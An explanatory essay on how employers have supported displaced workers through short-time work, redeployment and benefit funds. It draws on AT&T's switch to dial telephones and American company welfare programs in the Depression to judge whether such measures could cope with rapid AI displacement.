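# Can employers carry workers through rapid AI displacement? What history shows

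## How employers support workers whose jobs disappear

Employers usually dismiss workers whose work they no longer need, but they can also cut hours until business picks up, move workers to other jobs in the company, or pay them an income for a time after their jobs end. Companies, unions and governments developed these practices over the past century, mostly in response to recessions and new machinery. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in them, because software that can do much of the work of a clerk, a programmer or a call-centre agent might remove a great many jobs across many industries within a few years. Whether employers could support their own staff through such losses depends on how each practice works and the conditions it needs.

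### Three kinds of support

Under short-time work, a firm cuts hours instead of jobs, and a public fund replaces part of the lost pay. Economists call the share it replaces the replacement rate. If a factory loses half its orders and puts everyone on half hours, a replacement rate of 60 percent leaves each worker with 80 percent of normal pay, 50 from the factory and 30 from the fund. In some schemes the employer still owes social contributions on the lost hours. Some funds also charge firms more if they have used the scheme more, which economists call experience rating. Landais and Giupponi, in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, describe short-time work as the main policy tool for labor hoarding, which means keeping more workers than the firm currently needs. This benefits the employer only if the work comes back.

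Redeployment means moving workers whose jobs have disappeared into other jobs with the same employer. It can work even if the old work never returns, but the firm must have vacancies. It is easiest in a firm with an internal labor market, which fills posts by promoting, retraining and moving existing staff instead of hiring outside. The employer pays for the training and for the weeks or months in which the worker produces little. The worker may have to move house or accept a lower grade.

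The number of vacancies a firm has depends mostly on its growth and on how many people leave. For example, a firm of 10,000 that is not growing might lose 800 workers a year to quits and retirements. If software removes 3,000 of its jobs in one year, the firm can move some people into the posts that leavers have vacated, but it has no work for the other 2,200. Shrinking by attrition, without dismissals, would take almost four years, and the firm would have to keep paying the surplus staff in the meantime. If the same 3,000 jobs had disappeared evenly over a decade, the firm would have lost 300 a year, and normal departures would have more than covered the loss. Some large employers find more openings through secondment, in which they lend or transfer workers to another firm, often while still paying part of the wage. This requires another firm that is short of people.

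Company welfare programs are benefits or job security that an employer provides beyond wages and legal requirements. The most important form here is the benefit fund. The employer, and sometimes the staff, pays into it in good years, and people who lose their jobs draw an income from it. The fund works like insurance and can be cheap as long as few people claim at once. For example, if 1,000 workers earn 4,000 a month each and the employer contributes 1 percent of payroll, the fund receives 480,000 a year. If the benefit is half pay for six months, each claim costs 12,000, so a year's contributions cover 40 people. A layoff of 300 would cost 3.6 million, or seven and a half years of contributions, and would cut the payroll that feeds the fund by almost a third.

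### What a lost job costs the worker

This support is worth paying for only if losing a job does harm that finding another one doesn't repair. To measure that harm, economists use tax or social-security records to follow people after a mass layoff and compare their earnings with those of similar people who kept their jobs. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss the raises that the laid-off workers would otherwise have received. Economists study mass layoffs because individual performance explains less of who loses their job when a firm cuts, for example, a third of its staff.

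*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) provides the standard American estimates, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It follows men aged 50 or younger, with at least three years in the job, who left a firm of 50 or more employees as it shrank by at least 30 percent. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in an expansion earned 25 percent less than expected from the comparison group's earnings, and those who lost them in a recession earned 39 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still about 10 percent for the expansion group and 15 to 20 percent for the recession group. Over twenty years, with later losses discounted at 5 percent a year, the men lost a total of 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

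Some of that gap could come from the study's design. The comparison group includes only men who stayed with their employer in the layoff year and the two years after it, and such men probably earn more than similar men who change jobs. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, dropped this requirement. They matched each West German man who lost his job with a man in the same industry of similar age, tenure, wages and employer size, who could later quit or lose his own job. Men who lost their jobs in recessions still had long-run losses close to the American ones, about 15 percent of annual earnings for at least 15 years. Losses in recessions were more than double those in booms.

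German records also contain daily wages, so Schmieder and colleagues could separate lost work time from lower pay. In the first years, much of the loss comes from time without work. Later it comes mostly from lower pay, and most of the pay cut reflects a move to an establishment that pays comparable workers less. Workers partly choose where they go next, so this is more a correlation than a clean causal estimate. But if it is roughly right, a good part of what people lose is their place at a well-paying employer. Redeployment would preserve that place, but retraining would not if the next job were at a worse-paying firm. Unemployment insurance replaced only about 25 percent of lost earnings in the German data, since it does not cover a lower wage in the next job.

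Five years after a mass layoff, laid-off workers' earnings are down by about 10 percent in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 percent in Italy, Portugal and Spain, according to a comparison that VATT, the Finnish government's economic research institute, has summarized.

Earnings losses after a job disappears vary widely between people. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 15,500 Germans whose firms closed between 2000 and 2005 with a weighted average of up to 20 similar workers who had the same earnings history. The average loss over five years was 1.26 years of earnings, but the most common loss was only about three months, and 3,631 people earned more than their comparisons. A minority with catastrophic losses accounts for most of the average. Support would be far cheaper if employers could identify that minority in advance. *The Heterogeneous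 Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) trained a machine-learning model on Swedish plant closures, where earnings fell by 24 percent at first and about a third of that loss remained after ten years. The tenth of workers with the worst predicted losses did lose almost half their earnings, largely because they stayed out of work. The best simple rule for finding them was to look for older workers in routine occupations. But Hanushek and colleagues found that age, education, occupation, employer and similar traits explained only 17 percent of the variation in losses. The two findings are compatible, since traits may predict how a group will fare without accurately predicting how each member will. An employer who supports everybody will therefore spend much of the money on people who would have recovered anyway, while one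 who supports only the workers likely to do worst will miss many who end up with large losses.

### The employer's sum

In principle, keeping an idle worker is worthwhile for an employer as long as the worker's total pay while idle, less any subsidy, stays below the cost of dismissal. That cost is severance now, plus recruitment and training later if the work returns.

In a hypothetical example, a worker earns 4,000 a month, and her employer would spend 20,000 to dismiss her and then hire and train a replacement when business recovers. Without a subsidy, keeping her is worthwhile for up to 20,000 / 4,000 = 5 months. If a short-time work scheme covers 2,400 of her monthly pay, the employer pays only 1,600, and keeping her is worthwhile for up to 20,000 / 1,600 = 12.5 months. A subsidy of 60 percent of the wage therefore lets the employer keep her two and a half times as long before replacing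 her would be cheaper, which is why such schemes can change what employers do.

That sum takes for granted that the work will return. Suppose instead that the employer thinks it will return with probability $p$ and will know for certain after $m$ months. Write $D$ for the cost of dismissal, $R$ for the cost of rehiring and training, $w$ for pay and $s$ for the subsidy. Dismissing now costs $D + pR$ on average, because the employer rehires only if the work comes back. Waiting costs $m(w - s) + (1 - p)D$, because if the work stays away the employer pays for the wait and then dismisses anyway. Waiting is the cheaper course when

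$$m(w - s) < p(D + R).$$

If the work has an even chance of returning, the limits in the example halve, to 6.25 months with the subsidy and 2.5 months without it. If the work will never return, $p = 0$ and the right-hand side is zero, so no wait saves money, however short, and a subsidy only reduces the employer's loss.

If the firm has a vacancy elsewhere, the employer can save money by retraining the worker for it, even though her old job has gone for good. Suppose dismissing her and then recruiting and training an outsider for the vacancy would cost the same 20,000. Three months of retraining on full pay would cost 12,000, saving the employer 8,000.

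This calculation leaves out her own loss. If she fared like the average man in Davis and von Wachter's data, she would lose about 67,000 in a good labor market (1.4 years of pay) and about 134,000 in a bad one. An employer who counts only the 20,000 will let her go sooner than is best for everyone involved, which is the main economic argument for a public subsidy. The subsidy would cost the fund 30,000 (12.5 months at 2,400), less whatever it would have paid her in unemployment benefit. That is good value if it saves her job, but poor value if it only delays the loss by a year.

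### Temporary or lasting, one firm or many

The value of each kind of support depends on whether the employer's work is gone temporarily or for good. Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre (2022), in *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?*, conclude that short-time work can prevent costly layoffs in large temporary shocks but works less well in persistent ones, when workers need to move from shrinking firms to growing ones. Paying workers to stay in their old jobs then delays a move they will have to make anyway.

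Shocks from new technology tend to last, and the workers they displace do worse than most who lose their jobs. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how fast computer and software requirements had grown in each occupation. Americans who lost jobs in the fastest-changing occupations had the largest falls in earnings, because many lacked the skills their old occupation now required and moved to one that paid less. Technological change accounted for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Retraining workers before dismissal therefore looks more useful than waiting, provided the employer knows what to train them for.

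The other distinction is between a shock to one firm and a common shock, which hits many firms or industries at the same time. When a single firm shrinks in a healthy economy, its former workers can look for jobs at firms that are still hiring. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) studies layoffs under Sweden's last-in-first-out rule, under which seniority determines who is laid off. Workers who lost their jobs in small layoffs recovered fully, and only mass layoffs left permanent losses. The large estimates above come from mass layoffs and closures, so they overstate the losses from an ordinary dismissal. The study is indirect evidence about common shocks, because it compares large layoffs with small ones, not whole industries with single firms. But job losses do spread beyond the firm that makes the layoffs. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg)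 found that German regions lost many more jobs after a mass layoff than the layoff itself had removed, above all in the same broad industry.

A deep recession is widespread but mostly temporary, and short-time work suits it if the public fund has the money. The closure of one outdated plant is lasting but local, so redeployment or secondment may be enough. Rapid automation by AI could be both lasting and widespread, which is the hardest case because every kind of support could fail at once. A bank that automates its back office might plan to move people into customer service, but the same software could be cutting jobs there too. Other banks would also be cutting staff, leaving nowhere to second workers, and benefit funds would face their largest claims just as contributions fell. Clerical work is a likely place for this to happen, since nearly every industry employs clerks. *How Adaptable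 Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) counts 6.1 million Americans in occupations with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt, most of them in clerical and administrative roles.

American payrolls did not yet show a shock on that scale in June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employer support may be poorly suited to this kind of loss, because a firm can protect everyone on its payroll by hiring fewer beginners, and short-time work, redeployment and benefit funds do nothing for people it never hired.

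## AT&T and the telephone operators, 1920–1978

In the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. It ran most of the country's telephone network through regional subsidiaries. About half its staff were telephone operators, nearly all young women, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next six decades AT&T installed machines that let callers dial their own calls. Few employers have automated in better conditions, because the telephone business was growing, the change was slow, and it removed the work of a single occupation that most people soon left anyway.

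### Why conversion took so long

Almon Strowger invented the first mechanical switch in 1889. In later versions, turning a dial sent pulses down the line that moved selectors at the exchange until they reached the right telephone. Independent companies adopted the switch before AT&T, which installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, converted on 4 June 1978.

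*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives to explain the delay. Switching affected nearly everything else the firm did. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. In cities with several exchanges, a telephone number began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits. The local companies also had to rewire or rebuild exchanges, replace telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, and persuade regulators to approve new rates.

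The paper includes a small model of this problem. A firm carries out several activities, and each combines a task of its own with one shared task, in this case switching. When people do both tasks, the activity costs $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the saving from using the same technology for both. Automating one task saves $\alpha/2$. If the firm automates switching alone, it gains $\alpha/2$ but loses $\beta$, because the two tasks no longer match. Its costs therefore rise whenever

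$$\beta > \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.15$, for example, the cost goes up from 0.85 to 0.90. Automating everything would bring it down to 0.65, but the firm would have to pay for new equipment in every activity, which is worthwhile only if it has enough customers or the machines are cheap enough.

The number of customers also mattered because possible connections grow roughly with its square. A network of $N$ subscribers has $N(N-1)/2$ of them, about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and a billion for 45,000. In a big city a call might pass through several operators, and AT&T worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire. In a small town a few operators could handle every call, so dialing saved little. In 1917 AT&T's engineers therefore recommended conversion only for large cities with several exchanges, and smaller places followed as the equipment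 improved or the town grew. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019), a short history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, puts more weight on the steep rise in wages after the First World War. Both accounts could be right, since higher wages may have prompted AT&T to start converting while city size largely decided where it converted first.

### Quits, temporary staff and transfers

Switching an exchange to dial took a few minutes, but preparing for it took two to three years. Newspapers reported the plans, and customers received new telephones and directories in advance, so operators could see the change coming even without formal notice from managers.

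Those years mattered because operators left so quickly. Often as many as 40 percent resigned within a year, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of the dial telephone (1932). AT&T's engineers expected dialing to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent. If 40 percent of a staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 36 percent remain after two years and 22 percent after three. In theory, attrition could therefore have achieved almost the whole cut in the time it took to prepare an exchange. At a firm that loses 8 percent a year, 78 percent of the staff would remain after three years.

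In practice managers couldn't stop hiring, because the switchboards needed a full staff until the day of the conversion. They hired temporary operators whose jobs ended with it. This kept the service running and shifted some of the job losses onto recently hired women.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published yearly figures for one exchange, which moved nearly all its telephones to dial between the 1926 and 1927 counts.

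| Year | Experienced operators | Operators in training | Installation and maintenance men | Local calls per month (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 214 | 74 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 1926 | 244 | 35 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 1927 | 186 | 1 | 29 | 3.4 |
| 1928 | 157 | 0 | 19 | 4.2 |
| 1929 | 123 | 6 | 18 | 4.0 |
| 1930 | 120 | 4 | 25 | 4.0 |

From 1926 to 1930 the exchange lost 155 operators, including trainees, or 56 percent. The largest drop in one year was 92, a third of the operators, which is fewer than would have left at a 40 percent quit rate. The figures don't separate resignations from dismissals, but reduced hiring clearly accounted for much of the cut, since the exchange had almost no trainees after 1926. Few other jobs replaced the lost ones. The exchange employed 137 fewer women in 1930 than in 1926, and only 12 more installation and maintenance men.

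Nationally, growth in calls hid the reduction in operators needed per call. AT&T's operating companies had 143,979 operators at the end of 1930, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that they would have needed 69,421 more if each operator had still handled only as many calls as in 1921. Census counts of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, while AT&T was converting a third of its network to automatic switching. Price puts the number at about 342,000 in the middle of the century and 40,000 in 1984. Growth had a similar effect in London, where the minister in charge of telephones told Parliament that automatic exchanges had led to no staff cuts (Hansard, 1930).

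The telephone companies gave displaced operators limited help, asking local businesses to help find them work and rehiring some of them. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) cites a 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them at exchanges in other cities, and 33 had jobs in other industries, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and ended up with lower wages.

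The companies had been generous employers in other ways. Price describes libraries, athletic clubs, free lunches, disability plans, and dormitories for night staff in large cities. The companies used these benefits to attract and keep middle-class women when operators were hard to find, but they were worth little to someone who no longer had the job.

### The operators ten years later

A survey of 78 women can't show how they would have fared without the dial. To find out, Feigenbaum and Gross looked up women who were operators in the 1920 or 1930 census, in cities of up to 100,000 people, and traced 27,473 of them to the next census. Many had married and changed their names, so the usual method of matching records by name wouldn't work. The economists used FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users had already linked their relatives' census entries. For about three quarters of the traced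 operators, they also found working women in the same neighborhood who were close in age and had the same race, marital status and other traits.

They could then make a double comparison. If $O$ is the share of operators with some outcome ten years later, and $M$ is the share among the matched women, the effect of conversion is

$$(O_{\text{converted}} - M_{\text{converted}}) - (O_{\text{other}} - M_{\text{other}}).$$

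Comparing operators with matched women in the same city controls for anything else that affected working women there, such as a local slump, and the comparison with other cities controls for the normal difference between operators and the matched women.

In cities that didn't convert, roughly 24 percent of operators still had the same job a decade later. Conversion lowered that by 8 percentage points, or about a third. If every operator had been equally likely to leave, and 40 percent had left each year, fewer than 1 percent would have remained after ten years. A few women may have left and come back, but most of the turnover must have come from women who stayed briefly, while a smaller group made the job a career. Attrition doesn't protect workers who want to stay, as many operators aged 26 or over did. Without conversion, about 40 percent of them would still have been operators after ten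 years, and conversion cut this by 12 percentage points.

Operators in converted cities were about 4 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later, and those aged 26 or over about 7 points less likely. Among those who had work, conversion raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points, and the typical pay of their occupations was around 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This probably understates the loss. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median earnings of the women who worked in it that year. Their estimate therefore misses pay differences between employers within an occupation, and in the German records described earlier, moves to lower-paying employers explained most of the lasting cut in pay.

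AT&T's internal labor market made only a small difference to these averages. Conversion to dial made an operator 8 percentage points less likely to still be an operator, and only 1 point more likely to have a different job in the telephone industry. That 1 point leaves out some redeployment, because a woman who moved to the long-distance or information desk, or to a switchboard in another city, still counted as an operator. These desks needed experienced staff, which is part of the reason the loss was not larger. Price mentions a 1932 article in AT&T's own magazine about operators who had risen to chief operator or moved into accounting and engineering, but there were too few such careers to absorb the women whom the dial displaced. The new equipment also created technical jobs, but nearly all of them went to men, so they were closed to most of the displaced operators.

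### The women who came after

Feigenbaum and Gross used a different design to study women who had not yet started work. They had census data from 1910 to 1940 for nearly 3,000 cities, of which 332 had converted at least one exchange by 1940. They concentrated on the 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once. They compared the change among young women in each city after it converted with the change in cities that had not converted. The conversion dates were partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not convert until 1939.

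After a city converted to dial service, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. That removed almost 2 percent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city. Because so many women passed through operator work, the conversion may have closed off a first job to 10 to 15 percent of the generations that relied on it most.

Yet the share of these women who were working didn't fall. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. The loss of operator jobs was equal to 0.66 points, so a fall in employment of that size is near the edge of what the data can exclude. Evidence on where the women went makes the finding of no effect more believable. Among those working, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. The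 youngest tended to end up in restaurants, which paid less, and those in their early twenties more often in offices. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers such as doctors and lawyers found uses for women whom the telephone company would previously have hired.

This recovery didn't happen everywhere. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which employed mostly men, had less new office work for young women, and the loss of operator jobs outweighed the gains in other work. Young women's employment also fell after a conversion in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, and it fell more where the local slump had been deeper.

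The Depression cities are the closest this case comes to a shock that hit many employers at once. The telephone company and the technology were the same as before, but fewer other employers were hiring. AT&T could limit dismissals by planning ahead and not replacing people who left, but almost all the jobs that made up for the lost ones were outside the company, and those jobs stopped appearing when other firms were in trouble too.

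A single exchange could lose most of its work overnight, and at that level Feigenbaum and Gross are right that operators faced a more abrupt change than most workers at risk from automation today. Across the country, though, the change was very slow, which helped displaced operators as well as the company. Lowell still needed women at its switchboards after Lawrence had dials, and operators from converted cities were more likely to move away. An employer that introduces the same software in all its offices within a year would have no office still doing the old work where it could send people.

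## American company welfare programs in the Great Depression

The lunches, clubs and disability plans that AT&T's subsidiaries gave their operators were part of a wider movement that historians call welfare capitalism. In the 1920s many large American manufacturers offered factory workers pensions, insurance, savings plans and steadier work, none of which the law required. The Great Depression strained these programs far more than the switch to dial telephones had strained AT&T, because almost every industry lost business in the same few years. The work eventually came back, but American industry took more than a decade to recover fully, and few employers could wait that long.

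### What companies offered in the 1920s

In a large program, pensions, life insurance and sickness benefits usually grew with a worker's years of service. Savings and stock plans added company money to what workers put in, if they stayed. Some firms also lent workers money to buy houses. Apprenticeships and promotion from within gave workers a reason to learn the firm's methods. Many companies also ran a company union, in which elected workers met managers to discuss grievances and benefits but could not bargain as a trade union would.

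Moriguchi (2003), in *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts*, estimates that at least 200 firms had comprehensive welfare programs by 1929. These firms employed about 1.5 million people, or 15 percent of American production workers. Even among plants with more than 250 workers, only 28 percent had a pension plan in 1928, and 17 percent had a stock plan. The programs cost an average of around 2 percent of payroll, according to surveys from the 1920s. A firm that offered nearly everything would have spent about 6 percent, according to Moriguchi's companion paper, *Implicit Contracts, the Great Depression, and Institutional Change* (2003).

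Employers hoped company welfare programs would help them keep experienced workers and keep unions out. In *Reckoning with Welfare Capitalism*, Jacoby (1999) traces these programs to employers' efforts at the turn of the century to head off mass unions and a welfare state. By the late 1920s, those efforts seemed to have succeeded. According to Moriguchi, trade unions had 3.5 million members in 1928, 14 percent fewer than six years earlier, while the number of workers covered by company unions had doubled to 1.5 million.

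Nearly all these benefits depended on staying with the firm. Schlabach's *Rationality & Welfare* quotes a writer in the carpenters' union journal who complained as early as 1914 that workers who left almost always lost their pensions and bonuses. Under the usual rules, workers laid off for more than six or twelve months also lost their record of continuous service and the benefits that went with it. The programs therefore gave most to people who kept their jobs. Of the 14 leading firms that Moriguchi studied, only Procter & Gamble and Kodak had any kind of employment guarantee in 1929.

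### Promises that courts would not enforce

International Harvester, which made farm machinery, stated in its pension rules that the plan created no contract and gave nobody a right to a pension. When workers sued over pensions or profit shares that a company had refused to pay, judges consistently sided with the company because they regarded the benefits as gifts. Courts also would not enforce a promise of employment for more than a year. Workers had to rely on a company's concern for its reputation.

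Moriguchi uses game theory to work out when that would be enough. In her model, a company deals with one generation of workers after another. Young workers can put effort into learning skills that will make them more productive later. Outsiders can't verify those skills, so the two sides can't write an enforceable contract about them. The company instead promises steady work and extra pay to workers who learn. If the company dealt with workers only once, it would benefit from their skills and then withhold the extra pay. Workers would expect this and wouldn't bother to learn. When the company keeps dealing with workers, breaking the promise hurts it, because current and future workers may work less hard, stop learning or join a union.

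Suppose that breaking its promises saves the company $G$ now and costs it $L$ in every later year through lost cooperation. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar of next year's profit, which is lower if the company might not survive the year. In a simplified form of Moriguchi's condition, the company keeps its promises as long as

$$G < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L.$$

For example, if $G$ is 5 million dollars, $L$ is 1 million and $\delta = 0.95$, the future losses are worth 19 million today, and the company keeps its promises. If a slump gives the company a one-in-four chance of failing in any year, $\delta$ drops to about 0.71. The same losses are then worth only about 2.5 million, so the company gains by breaking its promises.

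Companies can make their promises harder to break by setting up what Moriguchi calls internal enforcement mechanisms, such as published rules, company unions and separate benefit funds. These help workers notice a broken promise and respond to it together, which raises $L$. A firm that has them should keep its promises through a deeper slump than a firm without them.

The condition can also fail in a healthy firm. A company that replaces its clerks with software may have excellent prospects and a high $\delta$. But if it will need few clerks in future, it loses little by breaking its promises to them, so $L$ is small. A firm automating most of an occupation might therefore break its promises even when it isn't short of money.

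### Fourteen firms in the slump

Moriguchi tested the theory on 14 large manufacturers, including Ford, General Motors (GM), General Electric (GE), US Steel, Du Pont, Kodak and IBM. She chose well-known companies with large resources because they were the most likely to keep their programs. The sample is therefore not representative of ordinary employers, who probably did worse.

At first all 14 firms shared out the available work by shortening hours, and they held employment and hourly wages fairly steady until early 1931. President Hoover was urging employers not to cut wages. Most of them also expected a short recession, which in the employer's calculation set out earlier is a reason to keep paying workers. International Harvester even made goods that it could not yet sell. By late 1931 industrial production was 30 percent below its 1929 level, and bank failures had made it hard for firms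 to borrow.

By 1932 seven of the 14 firms had cut 50 to 80 percent of their workers: Ford, GM, GE, Bethlehem Steel, International Harvester, Goodyear and Western Electric. Western Electric, which made AT&T's telephone equipment, had reported in 1931 that shorter hours had let it keep all its long-serving workers. It went on to cut 80 percent of its workforce, the most of any in the sample.

Work sharing also became harder to bear over time. Unlike in short-time work schemes, no public fund replaced the pay workers lost, so their incomes fell with their hours. Some who still had jobs called their pay "starvation wages". Many had accepted short hours in return for a pledge of job security but lost their jobs anyway.

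Companies dropped some benefits much more readily than others. A 1934 survey of 233 establishments found that companies had ended 52 percent of stock plans, 43 percent of paid vacation plans for wage earners, 35 percent of profit-sharing plans and 26 percent of training programs, but only 6.8 percent of pension plans and 1.2 percent of group life insurance plans. They had ended only 8.5 percent of vacation plans for salaried staff. As Moriguchi points out, the survey makes the programs look stronger than they were. It covered mostly very large plants and left out benefits that firms had suspended or reduced, and the surviving pension plans did nothing for workers who had been laid off. In 1932 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found severance pay at only 18 of 224 manufacturing establishments.

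Moriguchi ranked the 14 firms by how hard the slump hit them, how strong their internal enforcement mechanisms were, and how far they broke their promises. Her measure of broken promises combines wage cuts, job cuts, lost benefits and a lack of relief for workers in need. Eleven of the firms fall into three clear groups.

| Firms | Internal enforcement | Fall in sales | Cut in workforce | Broken promises |
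|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, Du Pont, Standard Oil of New Jersey, Kodak | Strong | About half or less | 20–28% | Few |
| GE, International Harvester, Bethlehem Steel, Goodyear | Strong | 57–74% | 53–58% | Some |
| GM, US Steel, Ford | Weak | 66–79% | 30–72% | Many |

Strong enforcement did not by itself predict fewer broken promises. The correlation between the two rankings was only −0.14, which is close to zero for a sample of 14. The depth of the slump mattered much more: the same calculation on Moriguchi's rankings of severity and broken promises gives a correlation of about 0.87. Since some of the firms with the strongest mechanisms were also among the hardest hit, a fairer test compares firms as if the slump had hit them equally. The correlation between enforcement and severity was 0.15, so the adjusted figure is

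$$\frac{-0.14-(0.15)(0.87)}{\sqrt{(1-0.15^2)(1-0.87^2)}}\approx -0.55.$$

That link is fairly strong and in the direction the theory predicts, but it rests on 14 firms and on rankings that involve a good deal of judgment. These figures come from the 2003 working paper, which describes its findings as preliminary. The journal version, *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts during the Great Depression* (Moriguchi 2005), covers the same number of firms and reaches the same conclusions about the slump and enforcement.

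Enforcement seems to have protected benefits more than jobs. GE, International Harvester, Bethlehem Steel and Goodyear had stronger enforcement mechanisms than US Steel, but all four cut more than half of their workers, while US Steel cut 30 percent and GM cut 50 percent. The four did, however, keep more of their programs and do more for the people they laid off.

### General Electric and General Motors

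GE and GM make a good comparison because the slump hit them about equally. From 1929 to 1933, sales fell by 67 percent at GE and 71 percent at GM, and both companies' shares lost about 90 percent of their value.

In the 1920s, GE made its promises to workers harder to break by putting more than $12 million into a pension trust and publishing its benefit rules. Elected workers sat with managers on joint committees, and workers at the company's plant in Erie, Pennsylvania, could appeal layoffs to such a committee. GM spent about 2 percent of payroll on benefits, compared with 5 to 6 percent at GE. GM had no company union until 1933 and nobody in charge of industrial relations at its head office until 1934.

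During the first two years of the Depression, GE's sales fell by half, but it kept 75 percent of its workforce by shortening hours and moving people between departments. GM, by contrast, laid off a quarter of its workers in the first year alone. But by 1933 GE had cut more than half of its jobs. Its efforts delayed many layoffs, perhaps by a year or more, but did not prevent them.

The two companies differed more in how their benefits changed. GE's spending on benefits fell from $10 million in 1931 to $6 million in 1933 and stayed near that level until 1936. About $2 million a year of this was paid out by an unemployment plan that GE had set up in 1930 after talks with employee representatives. Workers and the company contributed equally and ran the plan together. The payments were small relative to the number of people out of work. GE had employed about 88,000 people in 1929, so it had cut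 roughly 47,000 jobs, and $2 million comes to about $43 a year for each job lost.

GM's spending on welfare programs fell from over $9 million in 1931 to less than $2 million a year in 1933–36. The largest program was a savings plan, in which the company added 50 cents to each dollar that a worker saved and invested its contribution in GM stock. Workers received that contribution only if they stayed for five years and did not withdraw their savings. Many lost it when they were laid off, and others lost it because they needed their savings to live on. Of the workers who joined in 1928, 82 percent never received it. The forfeited money went back to GM, so the company made a profit on the plan in 1933 and 1935.

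Workers responded much as the theory predicts. At GE's largest plant, in Schenectady, New York, an outside union beat the company-sponsored council in 1936 by only 5,111 votes to 4,033. GE accepted the union without a fight, and their six-page first contract mostly restated existing company policy. Workers at GM no longer trusted the company and wanted rights that somebody else could enforce. In Flint, Michigan, they occupied the plants for six weeks before GM recognized their union in February 1937. The contract set out a detailed grievance procedure, and the union won stricter seniority rules for layoffs.

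GE's committees and trust funds may not deserve all the credit. Moriguchi suggests that GE's workers had skills that were more specific to the company and harder to replace. If so, GE had more to lose from a breach of trust, which may be why it both built the enforcement mechanisms and tried to keep its promises.

### The firms that kept their programs

Jacoby argues that welfare capitalism survived the Depression and adapted, contrary to older histories in which the Depression ended it. In his account, Kodak, the retailer Sears and the parts maker Thompson Products redesigned their programs in the 1940s and 1950s to compete with unions and the state, which prepared the way for a new group of non-union companies in the 1960s and 1970s. By 1948, non-wage benefits averaged 23 percent of labor costs in the United States, and 45 percent at large companies like Kodak.

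Moriguchi's data support part of this argument. Procter & Gamble and Kodak kept most of their programs and much of their workforce through the 1930s. Du Pont and Standard Oil of New Jersey ended some benefits but cut only about a fifth of their jobs and helped the people they laid off. IBM broke almost no promises and expanded its workforce by 18 percent, although its enforcement mechanisms were among the weakest in the sample. It rented out business machines and continued to collect rent on them.

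Most of these companies sold things that people kept buying in a slump, such as soap, film and petroleum. Kodak also made cameras and film at a steady rate through the winter and sold the stock in summer, so it didn't have to lay off workers every autumn. That worked for a seasonal dip, when managers knew that sales would return within months, but no company could have used it to wait out a four-year slump in the market for cars or steel.

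Moriguchi considers the survivors exceptions and regards GM and US Steel as more typical of large American firms. Her findings are compatible with Jacoby's argument, because company benefits could recover after the war even though they had failed many of the people relying on them in 1932. For those people, the company they worked for mattered most. Even Procter & Gamble and Kodak, which were among the firms that kept their promises best, lost around a quarter of their jobs, so many of their former workers needed an income from somewhere else.

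### The Rochester Plan

A few employers tried to provide that income themselves. International Harvester, GE, Procter & Gamble and Kodak all set up unemployment funds, and a group of companies in Rochester, New York, Kodak's home city, set one up together. *Marion B. Folsom and the Rochester Plan of 1931* (Holl, 1999) gives an account of the Rochester plan centered on the Kodak executive who designed it.

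Marion Folsom first proposed unemployment insurance to Kodak in 1921, when he was assistant to its founder, George Eastman, and tried again in 1927. Plant managers opposed the idea both times, and each recession ended before he could persuade them. The Depression convinced Kodak, and in February 1931 it and 13 other Rochester employers announced a joint unemployment insurance plan for their 26,000 workers, about a third of the city's industrial workforce. Kodak employed 13,000 of them, and the smallest firm employed 45.

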